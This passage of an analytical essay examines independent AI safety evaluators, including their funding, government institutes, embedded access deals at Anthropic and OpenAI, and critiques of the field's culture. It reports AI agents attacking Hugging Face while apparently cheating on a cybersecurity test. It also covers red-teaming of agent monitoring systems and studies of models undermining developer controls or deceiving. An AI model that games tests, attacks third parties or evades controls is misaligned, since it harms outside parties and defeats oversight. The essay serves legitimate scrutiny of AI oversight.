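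Smaller evaluators may find it harder to fund themselves without depending on the companies they assess. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators and says they need a viable business model. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid findings that would lose it the next contract. Philanthropy avoids this conflict but leaves evaluators, like the nuclear policy groups that lost the MacArthur Foundation's support, dependent on a few donors.

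Governments have set up specialised bodies too. The staff numbers below are the 2025 count's estimates of how many people at each body work on AI safety, not of its total staff.

| Body | Safety staff, 2025 | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 75 | Tests models by agreement; cannot compel a company |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 10 | Tests models by agreement; cannot compel a company |
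| European AI Office | 50 | Can demand documents, test models, restrict sales and seek fines |

The British government provided an initial £100 million in 2023 for the taskforce that became its institute, while the US Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The British institute is therefore the better equipped of the two, but neither can block a release. The European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the only one of the three with real legal authority. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. These powers are so new that they have hardly any record.

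### How good the science is

Specialists are better placed only if they can measure the danger. Evaluators usually give a model questions or tasks and study its responses to learn what it can do or to look for behaviour such as lying. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that both companies and evaluators consider the science far from sufficient to ensure that AI systems always behave as people intend. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, says evaluations are becoming less accurate as developers move from single models to groups of agents, because each addition brings more sources of variation.

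This weakens the case for relying on the community, but it doesn't show that anyone else could do better. An ordinary software auditor or a government inspector would face the same difficulty with less experience. Outside evaluators have also found faults that developers missed. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found more weaknesses.

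Members of the community also criticise one another in public, sometimes severely. In May 2026, METR reviewed part of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk from AI systems that automate AI research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its framing and the way it divided up the questions, and because earlier work had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

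METR went on to review two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in October and November, and by then Anthropic had given it much deeper access. This is good evidence that an evaluator can publish an unwelcome finding and still be allowed back. But METR had no power to make Anthropic revise its report or delay a model, so the case is weak evidence that such findings change what a company does.

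### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the most important test so far for outside evaluators. OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how its agents had behaved and worked together. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had two days on site at first and six in total after later visits, or at most 18 working days between them. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives the magazine a reason to be critical, but the investigators also openly acknowledged the limits of their work.

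The investigators had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, and that there was no good way to understand what large groups of AI agents were trying to do. This should lower confidence in the details of the investigation. But without the investigators, the public would have had to rely mainly on the accounts of the two companies involved, and Hugging Face could not see what had happened inside OpenAI.

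METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony about the incident to the US Senate in September. In November the state of California sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, said that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". A court has yet to decide whether that is true. The published sources do not establish how much the outside investigation contributed to the lawsuit. But a state, unlike a non-profit, can compel a company to hand over evidence, so evaluators who find a problem may achieve most by giving public authorities a reason to look further.

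In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the attack. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this in CNBC's report, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If that is true, the firings reduced evaluators' access to information, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds for them.

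### The pledges to let evaluators in

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to this, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match it. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord, which calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator.

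The details were difficult to negotiate. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

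The companies have reason to be cautious, because details of how they train a model would be valuable to a rival and evaluators may work for several developers. METR disclosed in August that it had suffered two security incidents earlier in the year, although it believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. But the details a company most wants to protect may be the ones an evaluator needs to judge the risk, so the right to remove confidential passages can also let a company hide bad news.

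Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. OpenAI announced its programme a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, the last two of which study how models work and behave. The table compares the two arrangements with the original proposal.

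| | Proposed in September | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's four pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Similar to risk staff, except customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Selected models, data and documents for each assessment |
| Talking to staff | Implied by employee-like access | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may speak freely only to approved staff; no assessor can read internal messages |
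| Checking the company's commitments | Yes | METR may publish on practices and incidents | Not among the tasks |
| Publication | Key findings without editorial control | No veto; narrow redactions that METR can publicly question | Differs by assessor |

Anthropic has largely kept its pledge, but so far with only one evaluator. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's embedded team may not share its work even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects, which protects secrets but makes it harder to get a second opinion. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

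Choosing Accenture, a consulting company, as another evaluator is harder to defend. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

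OpenAI's pilots are narrower than Altman's pledge but could still be useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work, but it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

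METR's main task at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The largest run is a sensible place to start because it probably produces the most capable model. But if OpenAI carried out ten large runs and only one had a serious problem, an assessor who saw one at random would miss it nine times in ten. OpenAI acknowledges that the task is less extensive than the assessment METR had proposed.

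The other two pilots give the public less information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of whether OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. thezvi notes that Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so it resembles technical help more than an audit.

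Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. In the same report, republished by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. This is a fair defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised employee-level access. On the evidence of November 2026, OpenAI has plausibly met the terms of the White House accord but hasn't kept that stronger pledge.

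### Profit and promises

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both companies feared what corporations such as Google would do with AI and said their own laboratories could be trusted. Schneier and Sanders argue that market incentives then turned both companies into corporate giants that protect investors instead of the public. Both filed to go public in June 2026, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

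The charge is partly right. A company worth a trillion dollars has far more to lose from a year's delay than a small laboratory, and employees who own shares would lose money too. But profit also pays for safety research that outsiders can't afford, and a company that customers distrust may lose business. Profit and safety conflict most when a model is profitable and the evidence of danger is ambiguous, which is when an independent decision would be most valuable.

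Company policies were meant to settle such conflicts in advance. In a 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on publishing risk reports, including the one METR criticised in May.

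Anthropic's reason is again the free-rider problem, since a developer that pauses alone may hardly reduce the danger. But a promise that depends on being well ahead protects people least in a close race, when every company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic could also make the change without asking anyone outside the company. A government can repeal a law too, but normally only after a public debate, and the decision doesn't belong to the regulated company.

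Evaluators' access also depends on the companies' consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is not truly independent, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. However, a bank can't remove its supervisors, and they can order it to correct serious problems they find. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect.

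Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms in October. Those terms address part of the criticism about independence, because Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but they don't address the criticism about authority. If a developer ended the arrangement, the evaluator could tell the public, which would embarrass the company and might prompt an investigation. That would deter only a company that cares about its reputation.

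No group in the AI safety community has everything it would need to be better placed than a general institution to handle AI risks. The developers' staff have the best information but work for companies that profit from more capable models. METR can criticise those companies but can't stop them. The European AI Office can restrict a model's sale but has limited experience and jurisdiction.

### A narrow culture

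In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community and treat this as a reason for scrutiny. In their account, people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk built the field through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. A student may read on a forum that AI is the most important problem, get career advice from someone who agrees, and then win a grant from a foundation with the same priorities. If that student later gives a high estimate of the risk, the estimate does not independently confirm the view they read on the forum.

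The small number of funders strengthens this effect. Coefficient Giving was the largest philanthropic donor for most of the field's history. In 2017 it also gave $30 million to OpenAI, one of the companies that independent safety researchers would later examine. Researchers who doubted Coefficient Giving's priorities had few other places to apply for funding.

The community's members are also close to the companies socially. METR has acknowledged in one of its reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the rules for financial auditors. Those rules exist because people find it hard to judge their friends severely, even when they are trying to be fair.

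METR judged Anthropic severely in May, which shows that personal ties haven't prevented serious criticism, though one critical review doesn't prove that they never soften a judgement. In a new field, the people who understand a technology well enough to examine it will often know the people who build it. METR could reduce the problem by working elsewhere and by keeping staff off reviews that involve their friends.

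Others reply that the community is no longer so narrow. Governments now fund a good part of the work, and the 2025 headcount includes Chinese organisations and university groups with no obvious link to effective altruism. It also includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, which are better known for work on AI's present effects on society. If such groups belong to the community, its culture is broader than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. But their staff may not accept that extinction is the main concern, and if that places them outside the community, the headcount is too high.

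A community with a narrow culture can also be right. People in this field had long predicted that a capable system might pursue a high score in ways its developers never intended. According to Tom's Guide, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The incident supports the community's understanding of how such systems can fail, but not any particular estimate of the probability of extinction. Shared assumptions probably have the most influence on those estimates.

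### Safety as part of ordinary engineering

A more radical objection is that AI safety shouldn't be a separate community. Bridge engineers define what the bridge must carry, follow established standards and answer to a regulator, rather than leaving safety to specialists with their own forums and donors. On this view, a separate safety team may even do harm, because product engineers can treat safety as someone else's job and executives can point to the team when critics complain. The number of specialists would also be a poor measure of safety, since a company in which every engineer worked carefully could be safer than one with a large safety department.

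The objection is strong where engineers know what a safe product looks like. A company that sells an AI system for reading X-rays can define its use, test it on past patients' scans and meet the same standards as other makers of medical equipment. Developers of general-purpose systems can't list everything customers will do with them, and don't fully understand what the systems have learned. Nobody has yet written a safety code for such systems comparable to those for bridges, partly because existing tests predict little about behaviour outside the laboratory.

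Industries with good safety records usually have safety specialists as well as careful engineers. In American aviation, manufacturers employ safety engineers, one agency certifies aircraft, and a separate board investigates accidents. That board can demand evidence from an airline and publish its findings without the manufacturer's permission. The evaluators who went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack did a similar job without either of those powers.

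Ordinary regulation would also have to draw on the specialists' knowledge. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A regulator could replace "appropriate" with a list of what a company must provide, such as unreleased models, training records and private interviews with staff. To write that list, it would need advice from people who have tried to evaluate a model without those things.
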